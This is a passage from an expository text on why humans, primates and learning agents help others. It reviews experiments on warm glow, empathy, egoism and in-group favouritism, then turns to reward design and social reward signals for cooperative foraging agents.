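An ape may also pull out a peg because it finds pegs interesting. *The nature of prosociality in chimpanzees* (2016) tested this at the same Ugandan sanctuary. For one group of chimpanzees, releasing a peg let a partner shake food out of a box, while for another it locked the box. If the chimpanzees cared about their partners, the first group should have released the peg more often than the second. The University of Birmingham's *Chimpanzees are 'indifferent' when it comes to altruism* reports that they showed no preference for giving or denying access to the food.

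Other results conflict with these. *Why help others?* (2023) describes token tests like the capuchins', in which most chimpanzees chose to feed their partner too. *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour* (2024) describes another peg experiment, in which chimpanzees released rewards more often when a partner was there and asking for them. It also reports that capuchins passed tokens to a neighbour, but did the same when the neighbour's compartment was empty. In Drayton and Santos's *Insights into Intraspecies Variation in Primate Prosocial Behavior* (2014), capuchins using a touchscreen did not favour feeding a partner, though they understood poorly what their choices did.

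Small details of a task seem to matter a great deal. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* (2023) reviews experiments in which capuchins became prosocial when they had to wait for their own food after choosing. The sight of food may override any interest they have in a partner. Some primates sometimes prefer outcomes that feed a familiar partner, but this preference is easily lost, and few of these tests show an animal giving up much to feed a partner.

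### Warm glow

People can say how they feel about giving, and economists have a theory of why they do it. The economist James Andreoni separated two motives that both lead to donations. A pure altruist cares how much help the needy get, whoever provides it. Someone motivated by "warm glow" gets satisfaction from the act of giving. If $x$ is the money a person keeps, $G$ is the total that everyone contributes to the cause and $g$ is that person's own gift, their satisfaction is

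$$U = U(x, G, g)$$

A pure altruist cares about $g$ only because it adds to $G$, while someone who gives purely for the warm glow doesn't care about $G$ at all. Suppose each donates $30 to a food bank, and the government then taxes each of them $10 and gives the money to the food bank. The pure altruist cuts the donation to $20, because the food bank gets $30 either way. The warm-glow donor gets no glow from a tax and so has little reason to give less. The same distinction applies to artificial agents, whose internal reward can depend on good outcomes for others or on the agent's own helpful acts.

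*Neural Responses to Taxation and Voluntary Giving Reveal Motives for Charitable Donations* (Harbaugh, Mayr and Burghart, 2007) used brain scans to look for both motives. The researchers gave 19 women $100 each and showed them a series of possible transfers between their own account and a local food bank's. Half were compulsory, like a tax, and the women could accept or reject the rest. One transfer of each kind, picked at random, took effect afterwards.

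When compulsory transfers gave money to the food bank, activity increased in the women's ventral striatum, an area deep in the brain that also responds when people receive money themselves. This fits pure altruism, since the women had no say in the transfers. Harbaugh and colleagues then used these responses to predict what each woman would do when she had a choice. Ten women had stronger brain responses to the food bank's gains than to their own, and they accepted 58% of the costly transfers, while the other nine accepted 31%.

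Voluntary transfers produced even more activity in parts of the striatum, and about 10% more reported satisfaction. Some of this increase could come from the freedom to refuse, since the women rejected 55% of the transfers that would have cost them money. When the researchers counted each rejected transfer as a payoff of zero, the difference in brain activity shrank but did not disappear. Harbaugh and colleagues take the remaining difference as support for warm glow, but it might equally be a general effect of choosing. As they point out, these areas responded more strongly in earlier experiments to rewards that people brought about themselves.

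Moll, Krueger and colleagues (2006), in *Human fronto-mesolimbic networks guide decisions about charitable donation*, had already found that donating engages the brain's reward system in the same way as receiving money. But the subgenual area, a region below the front of the corpus callosum, was active for donations and not for plain monetary rewards, according to the summary in *The Role of Self-Blaming Moral Emotions in Major Depression*. Moll and colleagues link that region to social attachment, which would loosely fit de Waal's idea that helping grew out of parental care.

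### Studies that did not find the glow

In *Neural reward-related reactions to monetary gains for self and charity*, Spaans, Peters and Crone (2018) scanned 31 young adults while they opened one of two curtains to reveal up to €4 for themselves, for a charity they had picked, or for both. Compared with trials on which nobody won anything, average activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, was 0.73 units higher when participants won for themselves, 0.54 higher when both won, and 0.22 lower when only the charity won. Yet participants rated winning for the charity just as enjoyable as winning for themselves.

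The response to the charity's gains varied between people. It was stronger in those who described themselves as more concerned for others (a correlation of 0.44), and they also gave more of a later bonus to charity. However, the strength of the brain response did not predict how much people gave. *Neural reward related-reactions to monetary gains for self and charity* (Spaans, Peters and Crone, 2020) repeated the work with 160 people aged 11 to 21. Charity-only gains again produced no response in the area on average, but this time people with a stronger response donated more.

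These results are better evidence against pure altruism than against warm glow, because opening a curtain at random isn't giving. Most participants in the first experiment realised that they had no influence over who won, and the charity's winnings cost them nothing. The sums were also small, and Spaans and colleagues note that the food bank could gain about ten times as much per transfer in the 2007 experiment.

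In *Separate Neural Systems Value Prosocial Behaviors and Reward*, Wang, Zhang and Jia (2019) pooled the locations of brain activity from 114 experiments. Prosocial acts activated the insula and parts of the temporal lobe, while rewards activated the caudate nucleus, thalamus and other areas of the usual reward system. They found no significant overlap between the two and concluded that the brain has no common currency for valuing them.

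That is more than the data can support. Only 19 of the experiments were about prosocial behaviour, barely above the minimum of 17 that the method needs, so the analysis could have missed a moderate overlap. Many imaging results also come from subtracting brain activity in one condition from activity in another. If researchers subtract the activity seen when people keep money from the activity seen when they donate it, and both are rewarding, the reward signal largely cancels out. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the two could overlap in individual people or at the level of single neurons. Their analysis is a good reason not to say that helping and being paid are the same in the brain, but it doesn't show that helping is unrewarding.

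### What a brain scan can say about motives

Suppose every study had found activity in the striatum when people give. It still would not follow that they give for the reward. Inferring a mental state from the activity of a brain region is known as reverse inference, and its strength depends on how selective the region is. Say that a region is active in 80% of tasks that people find rewarding and 40% of tasks that they don't, and that before the scan there was an even chance that helping is rewarding. Seeing the activity then raises the probability to

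$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.5} \approx 0.67$$

These numbers are invented, but the striatum is in fact not very selective. It responds to unexpected outcomes during learning, whoever gets the money. In one study that de Waal cites, men showed activity in reward-related areas when someone who had treated them unfairly was in pain. Activity in the areas associated with empathy is also ambiguous. In their review of the field, *How helping others helps us*, Kim and Sul (2026) warn that strong activity in the insula may mean either concern for the other person or distress at having to watch.

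Even if the activity does reflect pleasure, the pleasure may come from something other than helping. Kim and Sul mention that the striatum responds more strongly to giving when other people are watching, which suggests concern for reputation. People can also enjoy a result without having acted in order to enjoy it. A parent who calls the doctor for a sick child may be delighted when the child recovers, without having called for the sake of that delight. Harbaugh and colleagues partly address this problem by using responses to one set of transfers to predict choices about another, but predicting who will give doesn't show what they were aiming at.

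### Spending, effort and payment

Behavioural experiments avoid some of these problems. In 2008, Elizabeth Dunn, Lara Aknin and Michael Norton gave 46 people money to spend on themselves or on someone else, and those who spent it on others were happier afterwards. *Prosocial spending encourages happiness* (Kim, Adams and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with 133 people. The difference was not significant in the original analysis, but it was on a more direct measure of happiness.

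Larger preregistered tests, in which researchers fix their predictions and analysis in advance, have also had mixed but mostly positive results. Aknin, Dunn and colleagues published three in 2020. In the first, 712 participants bought something for themselves or for a stranger in need, and those who bought for the stranger reported being happier. In the second, nearly 2,000 people recalled buying something for themselves or for someone else, and their happiness did not differ significantly. In the third, more than 5,000 people did the same with revised instructions, and those who recalled spending on someone else reported being happier. So spending on others probably makes people a little happier, at least for a short time. *It's the Recipient That Counts* (Aknin, Sandstrom and colleagues, 2011) also found that people felt better after recalling money they had spent on someone close to them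 than on an acquaintance.

Outside the laboratory, helping is associated with lower stress, better mood and longer life. Most of this evidence is correlational, and happier people may simply help more. Kim and Sul note that helping can also lead to distress and burnout, so it does not always feel good.

The reward of helping seems to fade first when helping takes effort. Zheng and Tang (2026), in *Effort produces after-effects costly for others but valued for self*, had 40 people rapidly press a button with the little finger of their weaker hand to win up to 1 yuan for themselves or for an anonymous stranger. The required effort ranged from 10% to 90% of each person's maximum, and success brought the money only half the time. Scalp electrodes recorded the reward positivity, a brain signal that is larger after good outcomes.

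For the larger sums, the signal shrank with effort when the money was for the stranger. When the money was for the participant, the signal tended to grow with effort, but this trend narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants also pressed more slowly for the stranger and were less willing to work for a stranger when they had a choice. If the signal reflects how rewarding the outcome is, then $h$ falls as the required effort rises instead of staying fixed, at least for strangers and small sums. Helping then becomes less likely both because it takes more effort and because it is less rewarding.

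Another test is to reward children for helping. If a child helps only for what it gets, rewards should increase helping, and stopping them later should do no harm. Warneken and colleagues' experiments had already shown that 18-month-olds, like the chimpanzees, pick up a dropped or unreachable object for an adult about as often with a reward as without one. In 2008, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello gave 20-month-olds a material reward for helping, or praise, or nothing, and then gave all of them more chances to help. The children who had received material rewards helped less than the others. Praise had no such effect.

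When children help less after being rewarded for it, psychologists call the effect overjustification, meaning that the external reward displaced a motive that was already there. The children might also just be disappointed that the rewards stopped, which would reduce helping whether or not they had an earlier motive. But the children who were never rewarded kept helping, so something else must have sustained it. That could be pleasure in the other's success, but it could equally be enjoyment of joining in with an adult.

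### Is a rewarded helper selfish after all?

If helping makes the helper feel better, perhaps people help only for their own benefit. This view is called psychological egoism, and the psychologist Daniel Batson spent much of his career trying to test it. He gave people an easier way to feel better than helping. People who help to end their own distress should leave if leaving is easy, but leaving gains nothing for people who want the victim to be better off.

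In a 1981 experiment by Batson and colleagues, 44 women watched what they believed was a live broadcast of a student called Elaine receiving electric shocks. Some could stop watching after two trials, and others would have to watch them all. To vary empathy, the experimenters made Elaine's values and interests look either similar to the participant's or different from them. Then they asked whether the participant would take the remaining shocks in Elaine's place. The table gives the share who agreed.

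| | Easy to leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed different | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seemed similar | 91% | 82% |

When Elaine seemed different from them, people mostly helped only if they could not get away, as would be expected if they were motivated by personal distress. When she seemed similar to them, being able to leave easily made no real difference to whether they helped.

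Robert Cialdini and colleagues replied in 1987 that empathy also makes people sad, and that helping may relieve this sadness while walking away does not. In one of their experiments, people who felt empathy helped less if they believed a drug had temporarily frozen their mood, so that helping could not improve it. Batson's group answered two years later with experiments in which people who felt empathy helped just as much when they expected something else to cheer them up soon.

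In 1997, Cialdini and colleagues reported that empathic concern no longer predicted willingness to help once they accounted for "oneness", the extent to which people see themselves in the other person. If oneness explains helping, then helping someone close is partly helping oneself. Batson and colleagues reported in the same year that empathy increased helping whether or not the person in need belonged to the participant's own group, and that measures of self-other merging could not explain the effect. The experiments have made several simple versions of egoism look implausible, but defenders of egoism can always propose another hidden benefit.

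De Waal thinks the question of how altruistic altruism is has no satisfactory answer, and that trying to remove the self from the process is futile. He readily concedes that helping another amounts to helping oneself. De Waal and colleagues cite Cialdini's 1997 paper to support their claim that empathy gives the observer a stake in the other's welfare. But he denies that this makes the helper selfish. A truly selfish individual could easily walk away from someone in need, while an empathic one cannot, and the empathic individual's reward comes "exclusively via the other".

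His reply is a good answer to the idea that any reward makes an act selfish. As the discussion of learning showed, a reward can strengthen a habit without being the helper's aim. In a survey of 15,545 Americans, Lok and Dunn (2022), in *Are the benefits of prosocial spending and buying time moderated...*, found that spending on others was associated with greater happiness even among people who did not think it would make them happier. Those people were probably not spending the money to feel good.

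But "exclusively" is too strong, because an observer who shares another's distress can also feel better by looking away. De Waal himself notes that people cover their eyes at gruesome moments in films, which relieves the viewer but doesn't help the victim. His capuchins stopped sharing when they could no longer see their partner. Only sympathetic concern gives the observer a reason to prefer helping. Among the women who saw Elaine as similar to themselves and were free to stop watching, 91% offered to take the shocks in her place.

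## Why people favour their own group

The women who saw Elaine as similar to themselves were much more willing to take shocks in her place. Belonging to the same group can also make people more willing to help, even when the group means very little. In a common procedure, the minimal group paradigm, experimenters divide strangers by a trivial test, such as whether they prefer paintings by Paul Klee or Wassily Kandinsky. People then give more to members of their own group than to outsiders, which psychologists call in-group favouritism.

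People may favour their own group because members' gains are more rewarding to them, which makes the intrinsic reward $h$ larger for helping a member than an outsider. Or they may expect the group to repay them later, in which case $p$, the probability that helping brings a return, is higher for a member. Both explanations fit the break-even condition for helping.

Now suppose no one can ever learn who helped. Helping can't bring a return, so $p$ is zero for both members and outsiders. Favouritism should disappear if it depends entirely on expected repayment, and stay just as strong if it depends entirely on preference. If both matter, it should weaken but not disappear.

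### Preference and expectation

The preference account comes from the social identity approach of the psychologists Henri Tajfel and John Turner. People who identify with a group come to see its interests as partly their own, so they want to help its members much as they want to help themselves. This resembles Cialdini's "oneness", but it can extend to members they have never met.

The expectation account is mainly the work of Toshio Yamagishi, who called it bounded generalized reciprocity. It is generalized because any member may return a favour done for another member, and bounded because people expect this only within the group. *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism* lists three parts to the theory: people trust other members to cooperate, they want a cooperative reputation among them, and they expect help from members in general, not necessarily from the ones they helped.

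Trust alone gives a selfish person no reason to help. In a donation game played only once, a selfish person who trusts their partner to help can safely take that help and give nothing. Trust leads to helping only if the person also cares about their reputation, dislikes exploiting people who cooperate, or has a habit of returning help. Disliking exploitation is a preference, so the explanations based on trust and on preferences partly overlap.

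Yamagishi and Nobuhiro Mifune tested the role of reputation with a dictator game, in which one person divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. *Investigating the Evolution of Ingroup Favoritism Using a Minimal Group Interaction Paradigm* reports that dictators favoured their own group when both people knew each other's group, but not when only the dictator knew the other person's group. Preference alone does not easily explain this difference, because the recipient's group and possible gain were the same in both cases.

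### The gains-and-losses experiments

Other dictator games had found favouritism even in private. Everett, Faber and Crockett (2015) tried to settle the question in *The influence of social preferences and reputational concerns on intergroup prosocial behaviour* by having each person make many public and private choices about members of both groups.

The experimenters recruited 80 students for two experiments and excluded 21, mostly because they had seen through the set-up, which left 29 in one experiment and 30 in the other. After the painting test, the experimenters told all the participants they were in "Group A". Each participant got £18 and made 40 choices between two lotteries for another person. Choosing the better lottery was sometimes free and sometimes cost the participant £1 or £3. In the gains experiment, the better lottery gave the other person a higher chance of winning £5 or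 £10, and in the losses experiment it gave them a lower chance of losing that amount.

Participants were told that one choice, picked at random, would take effect. If that choice was public, the receiver would learn the participant's decision and group, but if it was private, the receiver would never find out about the game. In fact there were no receivers, since everyone had the same role. The table shows how often participants paid to help.

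| | Own group | Other group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains, public | 67% | 58% | 9 points |
| Gains, private | 57% | 49% | 8 points |
| Losses, public | 71% | 66% | 5 points |
| Losses, private | 61% | 56% | 5 points |

Publicity raised helping by about ten points for both groups. The difference between groups was nearly the same in private as in public, as the preference account predicts. Everett and colleagues conclude that reputation matters for helping in general but does not drive favouritism.

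The gains experiment provides fairly good evidence against a purely reputational explanation. In the losses experiment, the favouritism itself narrowly missed statistical significance in the main analysis. Neither experiment was large enough to rule out a modest effect of publicity on favouritism. The design may also have encouraged people to treat the groups differently, because each participant saw both groups repeatedly, whereas Yamagishi and Mifune's dictators made only one decision each.

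Everett and colleagues also tested whether favouritism varied with how much the receiver gained relative to the participant's cost. If people weigh an extra reward for helping members of their own group against the cost, group membership should matter most when the choice is close, because they would help anyone if the gain were large enough and nobody if it were too small. The receiver's expected gain ranged from one to three times the participant's cost. People helped more when the ratio was higher, but favouritism did not vary significantly with it.

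They therefore suggest that people follow a rule of thumb, "help your own group", which became automatic because it had worked in the past. A habit that formed because the group repaid favours could persist when nobody is looking, like the learned altruism that de Waal describes. The experiments make it unlikely that people were calculating a return when they chose in private, but they could still have learned to favour their group because it had repaid them before.

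### Larger studies

Balliet, Wu and De Dreu (2014) pooled many experiments in *In-group favoritism in cooperation* and found that people cooperate more with their own group than with outsiders, by a modest 0.32 standard deviations on average. If you picked one decision about a member and one about an outsider at random, the decision about the member would be more generous about 59% of the time.

The effect was 0.19 in settings such as dictator games, where the recipient cannot do anything in return, and 0.42 in social dilemmas, where each person's outcome depends on the other. It was also stronger when both people knew that they shared a group than when only one did. So people show some favouritism even when the partner cannot repay them, but much more when the partner's behaviour matters. This fits Yamagishi's theory better than the results of the private lotteries did.

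Romano, Sutter and colleagues, including Yamagishi, then ran a much bigger test, reported in *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (2021). In it, 18,411 people played a prisoner's dilemma with partners from their own country, from another country, or of unknown nationality. Each player had 10 units and could give any number of them to the partner, who received double the amount given. Half the choices were private, and the researchers said they would publish the other half online under a pseudonym.

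In all 42 countries, people gave more to compatriots, and the difference was significant in 39. The average effect was 0.22. People were slightly more generous to everyone when their choices were public, but their favouritism did not differ significantly from when choices were private. Most participants played for hypothetical money, though in three countries the researchers paid a random subset and found no difference.

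The result contradicts the prediction that favouritism occurs only when others are watching. It is weaker evidence against Yamagishi's broader theory, since publishing a choice under a pseudonym gives the group little opportunity to repay anyone. Participants also expected compatriots to give more, and these expectations were correlated with favouritism. It is less clear whether the expectations caused the favouritism, because someone inclined to favour compatriots may assume that compatriots feel the same way.

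Tateishi and Imada (2026) reach a similar view in their review, *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*. Studies consistently find that people expect more cooperation from their own group, but the results are mixed on whether people care more about their reputation there. In one experiment, a picture of watching eyes made people more generous only to members of their own group. In several others, concern for reputation increased cooperation with outsiders as much as with members. People also expect outsiders to gossip about them.

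Tateishi and Imada asked 604 people in Japan to rate donors who had given or refused money to someone with a good or bad record. Participants judged refusing a good person more harshly than refusing a bad one, among outsiders as well as within their own group. The recipient's record mattered more within the group only when participants were judging donors who had given. If reputation also matters among outsiders, it can't easily explain why people favour their own group.

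Favouritism also seems to be strongest in people who care about others. Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup (2025), in *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, gave 1,850 people choices between keeping more money and giving up a little so that someone else gained more. The odds of a generous choice were 4.6 times as high when the other person belonged to the participant's group. The groups were arbitrary, but participants had just competed against an outsider for a bonus, which may have made the effect larger. People with more prosocial preferences discriminated more. That makes sense if favouritism comes from an inner reward, because someone who gets little reward from helping anyone would have little reason to favour their own group.

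### Empathy and reward for members and outsiders

If the preference account is right, helpers' brains should respond more strongly to members of their own group. Grit Hein and colleagues looked for this in sports fans, and *The influence of group membership on the neural correlates involved in empathy* summarises the results. Activity in the left anterior insula was greater when fans saw a supporter of their own team in pain than when they saw a rival supporter in pain. Fans with a larger difference were more willing to take on some of a fellow supporter's pain rather than a rival's. *A Meta‐Analysis of Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging Studies on In‐Group and Out‐Group* (2026) also found stronger responses to group members during empathy tasks, in areas associated with the sensory and emotional sides of empathy.

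There is also some evidence for a difference in reward. In *Neural bases of ingroup altruistic motivation in soccer fans*, 27 men squeezed a handgrip to earn money for themselves, for anonymous fans of their club, or for anonymous people who followed no club. The subgenual area, which Moll and colleagues link to attachment, responded more strongly when the money was for fellow fans. *Happy for Us not Them* found that adolescents' nucleus accumbens responded differently to a relative's winnings than to a stranger's. This may help explain why Spaans and colleagues saw no average response to winnings for a charity.

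An experiment with rats separates empathy from reward more clearly. In *Neural correlates of ingroup bias for prosociality in rats*, rats released trapped rats of their own strain but not those of an unfamiliar strain. A network that included the insula was active whichever strain the trapped rat belonged to, but the striatum was active only when the trapped rat was of the free rat's own strain. Activity in the nucleus accumbens correlated with helping and appeared as a rat approached a trapped member of its own strain.

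These rats may have registered the stranger's distress without being motivated to end it, so the shared distress in de Waal's account may not be enough to produce help. They were also probably not thinking about their reputations. But the experiment does not show that the striatal activity caused the helping, and an unfamiliar animal could have deterred them for other reasons.

### What favouritism costs outsiders

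When the intrinsic reward for helping depends on group membership, people may help members of their group but not outsiders who need help just as much. Suppose helping lowers the helper's other rewards by 1 and brings an intrinsic reward of 1.5 if the recipient is a member, but 0.5 if not. The helper will help every member and no outsider, even if each would benefit equally.

Group bias is worse if an outsider's loss becomes rewarding, because someone who enjoys that loss might even pay to cause it. When the fans in Hein's study saw a rival supporter in pain, activity increased in the right ventral striatum, which many researchers associate with pleasure at another's misfortune. A scan alone can't establish that the fans felt pleasure, for the same reasons that it can't establish a warm glow. But this interpretation is plausible because one team's loss is often its rival's gain.

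In most experiments, people neglect outsiders rather than attack them. Balliet, Wu and De Dreu found that discrimination came from favouring members, not from a wish to harm outsiders, and Romano and colleagues found the same across countries. Helping one's own group also does not necessarily leave less help for others. In Everett and colleagues' experiments, the people who helped members most also tended to help outsiders most.

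When everyone helps only their own group, people gain less on average than if they also helped outsiders. In the donation game with $b = 3$ and $c = 1$, if half of all meetings are between groups, the average gain falls from 2 to 1. *Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity* calls favouritism a puzzle for this reason. It also points out that, without some special assumption, an individual who helps only members does worse than one who helps nobody. A stronger inner reward for helping members would explain why people do it, but not why selection favoured such a reward.

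### Learning agents with groups

Favouritism can also arise among artificial agents that have no intrinsic reward. Smit and Santos (2024), in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, simulated 50 Q-learning agents, 45 in a majority group and 5 in a minority. In each donation game, the donor knows whether the recipient has a good or bad reputation and whether the two belong to the same group. Donors can therefore learn to discriminate by reputation, group, or both.

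Smit and Santos varied the social norm, the rule that assigns reputations. Under image scoring, donors earn a good reputation by helping and a bad one by refusing. Under stern judging, donors earn a good reputation by helping recipients with good reputations and refusing those with bad ones, and a bad reputation by doing the opposite. A population can use one rule for interactions within groups and another for those between groups, which gives 256 possible norms. Smit and Santos measured cooperation by how often donors help, and fairness by dividing the worse-off group's average payoff by that of the better-off group.

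They first worked out mathematically which combinations of norms and strategies are stable, meaning no agent gains by switching. If the majority never helps, the minority cannot sustain cooperation even among its own members, but the majority can still cooperate if the minority never helps. Some norms that treat the groups differently allow an outcome in which majority agents help only each other and minority agents help nobody. Other unequal norms still allow fair cooperation.

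Even with a benefit ten times the cost, agents often failed to learn fair and cooperative outcomes that were stable in theory. Stern judging for all interactions worked best. In the shorter *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity* (2024), Smit and Santos combined stern judging within groups with image scoring between them. Agents sometimes learned to cooperate fairly, but often only the majority benefited. With smaller benefits, the success of even stern judging depended heavily on how many agents cooperated at the start.

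In these simulations, repayment through reputation is enough to produce favouritism in agents with no preference for their own group. This does not establish that people's favouritism arises the same way, especially since it persists in private.

Gao and Ventresca (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, took the opposite approach and built the preference into the reward. Their agents play Cleanup and Harvest, and each has links to some of the others in a social network. The links don't affect who can meet or who can pick which apples. They determine only whose apples give an agent intrinsic reward, in addition to the reward for its own. Gao and Ventresca compared three versions in networks of 5 to 20 agents:

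| Whose apples are rewarding | What happened in Cleanup |
|---|---|
| Everyone the agent has a link to | An agent with the most links did most of the cleaning and got the fewest apples |
| Members of a clique, here three agents who all have links to one another | Some members cleaned and others harvested, while agents outside any clique never cleaned |
| Neighbours on the shortest route to the best-connected agent | The best-connected agent harvested while others cleaned |

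In the clique version, agents outside a clique collected more apples than those inside. The reward design partly causes this, because an agent with no clique is rewarded only for its own apples and so remains purely selfish. In a clique of three, every member gets the same reward for an apple, whoever picks it, so a member can spend all its time cleaning and still earn reward, though its own fitness suffers.

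Outsiders here exploit the group's generosity, because an agent that cleans the water makes apples grow for everyone. In the donation game, a donor can choose who gets the benefit, so outsiders go without it.

In Harvest, the clique members learned to fire the punishment beam less than outsiders did. But in a typical five-agent network, one clique member ended up firing it about three times as often as the other two members, to its own detriment. Gao and Ventresca interpret this as altruistic punishment that protects the clique's apples, and the outsiders' even more frequent firing as selfish competition. They infer these purposes from the agents' links and rewards, since the act is the same in both cases.

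## A model of socially aware learning agents

Gao and Ventresca decided in advance whose apples would reward each agent. For their 2011 foragers, Sequeira and colleagues wrote two social rewards by hand but used a computer search to find how much weight to give each so that the two foragers did well as a pair. The method comes from earlier work on single agents.

### Searching for a reward

Programmers usually reward an agent for the thing they want from it, such as collecting food. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, considered whether a different reward might lead the agent to collect more. They define the optimal reward function as

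$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in R}\ \mathbb{E}\,[F(h)]$$

Here $R$ is a set of candidate reward functions, $h$ is the life history of an agent that learns from $r$, and $F(h)$ is the agent's fitness over that life. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over many lives in different environments.

The definition involves two nested searches. In the inner search, an agent looks for a policy that brings it a lot of reward during its life. The outer search compares whole lives and keeps the reward function whose learners achieve the highest fitness. In nature, evolution performs the outer search, so an evolved reward is a proximate cause of behavior and exists because of its effect on fitness.

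In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, an agent lives for 75,000 steps on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by 1 for every step on which it is not hungry. Water adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions. The best one penalised the agent by 0.05 per step for being both hungry and thirsty, but by only 0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best purely food-based one penalised thirst in this way. When the penalty gave agents too strong an incentive to drink, they did not eat often enough.

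The effect can be much larger. Singh, Lewis and colleagues simulated a bird looking for a worm at the ends of three corridors in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010). Each time the bird eats the worm, a new one appears in one of the other two corridors, and the bird cannot see the new worm until they are in the same cell. The table shows how many worms the bird ate in 10,000 steps, averaged over 200 runs.

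| What the bird gets reward for | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.09 |
| Nothing (it moves at random) | 60.5 |
| Eating, plus actions it has not tried recently in the same place | 408.7 |

When the bird was rewarded only for eating, it got stuck, because its model of the world predicted worms where it had found them before. It got far more food with the best reward function, which gave a weight of only 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to trying something it had not done recently.

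Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, attribute such results to the agent's limitations. They let the bird see the worm and varied how many steps ahead it could plan. The extra reward helped birds with a short planning horizon, but made no difference once they could plan eight steps ahead, because they could then reach any worm without it. They conjecture that, in general, an agent with no limitations would gain nothing from a reward that differs from its designer's goal.

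That reasoning does not apply to a social dilemma, where a forager that plans perfectly for its own benefit may starve its companion. If the outer search scores the pair by their combined fitness, a reward that changes the forager's behaviour can still raise the score, however well the forager plans.

### Why reward shaping cannot do the same

Adding a reward does not always change what an agent should do. Programmers often add extra rewards to speed up learning, a practice known as reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed how to do this without changing the best policy. The programmer assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives the extra reward

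$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Each step therefore adds the potential of the new state, and the next step takes it away again. Over an endless run, everything cancels except the starting point:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

As *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, this requires a discount factor below 1 and bounded potentials. Every policy's return then shifts by the same constant, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

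Suppose a programmer wants a forager to stand beside some food without eating it, and gives the cell beside the food a potential of 1 and every other cell 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the forager gets 0.9 for arriving, loses 0.1 for each step it stays, and loses 1 when it leaves. If it leaves on the step after it arrives, its discounted total is $0.9 - 0.9 \times 1 = 0$. The total is also zero if it waits three steps before leaving. Waiting brings no lasting advantage, so if eating was the better choice before the programmer added the potential, it still is.

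This argument also holds with a second agent, because the cancellation depends only on the sequence of states. If eating was better than restraint before potential-based shaping, the shaping cannot make restraint a forager's best response, whatever the other agent does.

Shaping can still affect what agents learn in practice. Singh and colleagues cite a proof that shaping is equivalent to starting the agent with different estimates of $Q(s,a)$, which learning gradually overwrites. In a repeated donation game, where mutual help and mutual refusal can both be stable, different starting estimates might lead two learners to help each other. But shaping cannot make helping worthwhile if it never increases the helper's total reward from the game.

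*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes several methods for converting intrinsic rewards into a form that leaves the best policy unchanged. One method shrinks the intrinsic reward until it has no influence by the end of training. This makes sense for curiosity, which helps an agent explore but may distract it later. If a programmer did this to a reward for helping, the agents would have no lasting reason to help when doing so leaves them worse off overall.

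### The social signals

Sequeira and colleagues based their social rewards on PSI, a theory of human motivation by the psychologist Dietrich Dörner. Dörner's group turned the theory into a computer program in which a simulated creature on an island looks after its needs for water, fuel and a predictable environment. Detje's *Die Einführung eines Affiliationsbedürfnisses bei PSI* describes a plan to add a need for affiliation. The creature's affiliation level sinks slowly. "Legitimacy signals" from other creatures raise it, as smiles and hugs do for people, and "anti-legitimacy signals" lower it further.

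A creature sends legitimacy signals only when one of its own needs has just been satisfied, so another creature can get them by helping it. The helper receives this approval promptly, even if nobody ever returns the favour. Detje did not expect this to make every creature kind, since one that got most of its approval from a single other creature might want to get rid of any rival for that creature's attention. The program had only one creature on its island at the time, so Detje's example of how to satisfy the new need was a teddy bear for it to kiss.

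PSI also has internal legitimacy signals, which depend on whether an agent's actions meet its own standards. Sequeira and colleagues wrote an external and an internal signal to match, and added them to the reward for food. At each step, let $L$ be 1 if the agent was the last to eat, $N$ be 1 if it is at a food source, $E$ be 1 if it tries to eat, and $O$ be 1 if another agent in the same cell tries to eat. Each is otherwise 0. The three signals are then

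$$\phi_F = \text{full} - 0.15\,\text{hungry}$$
$$\phi_e = L\,N\,O\,(1-2E)$$
$$\phi_i = L\,N\,(1-2E)$$

The extrinsic signal $\phi_F$ is 1 when an agent is full and $-0.15$ when it is hungry. An agent's fitness is the sum of this signal over its life. The internal signal $\phi_i$ gives the agent that ate last a reward of 1 for each step it stands at the food without eating, and $-1$ if it tries to eat again. The external signal $\phi_e$ does the same, but only when another agent is there and trying to eat. Both social signals are zero for an agent that was not the last to eat, so it can eat without penalty.

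The agent learns from a weighted sum, with each weight between 0 and 1:

$$r = \theta_F\,\phi_F + \theta_e\,\phi_e + \theta_i\,\phi_i$$

The two social signals overlap because $\phi_e$ is $\phi_i$ multiplied by $O$. Whenever the external signal is not zero, the internal one has the same value, so an agent that shows restraint earns both rewards when others are present but only the internal one when it is alone. The internal signal resembles Andreoni's warm glow because it rewards the act whether or not anyone benefits.

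The signals differ from PSI's in two ways. The program computes them from who ate last, instead of having agents send them. They also never satisfy a need. In PSI, approval raises a level that falls again over time, whereas these foragers can earn the same reward for restraint on every step.

### Three foraging problems

Two agents forage on a small map. A corridor of eight cells runs along the bottom, and dead-end branches lead up from its first, third, sixth and eighth cells. Food is at the top of the branch from the third cell, or at the top of both this branch and the one from the sixth. Each agent can move in four directions or try to eat. It observes its own position, whether it is hungry, satisfied or full, whether food or the other agent is in the same cell, and whether it was the last to eat. A meal makes it full for one step, and it becomes hungry after 30 steps without food.

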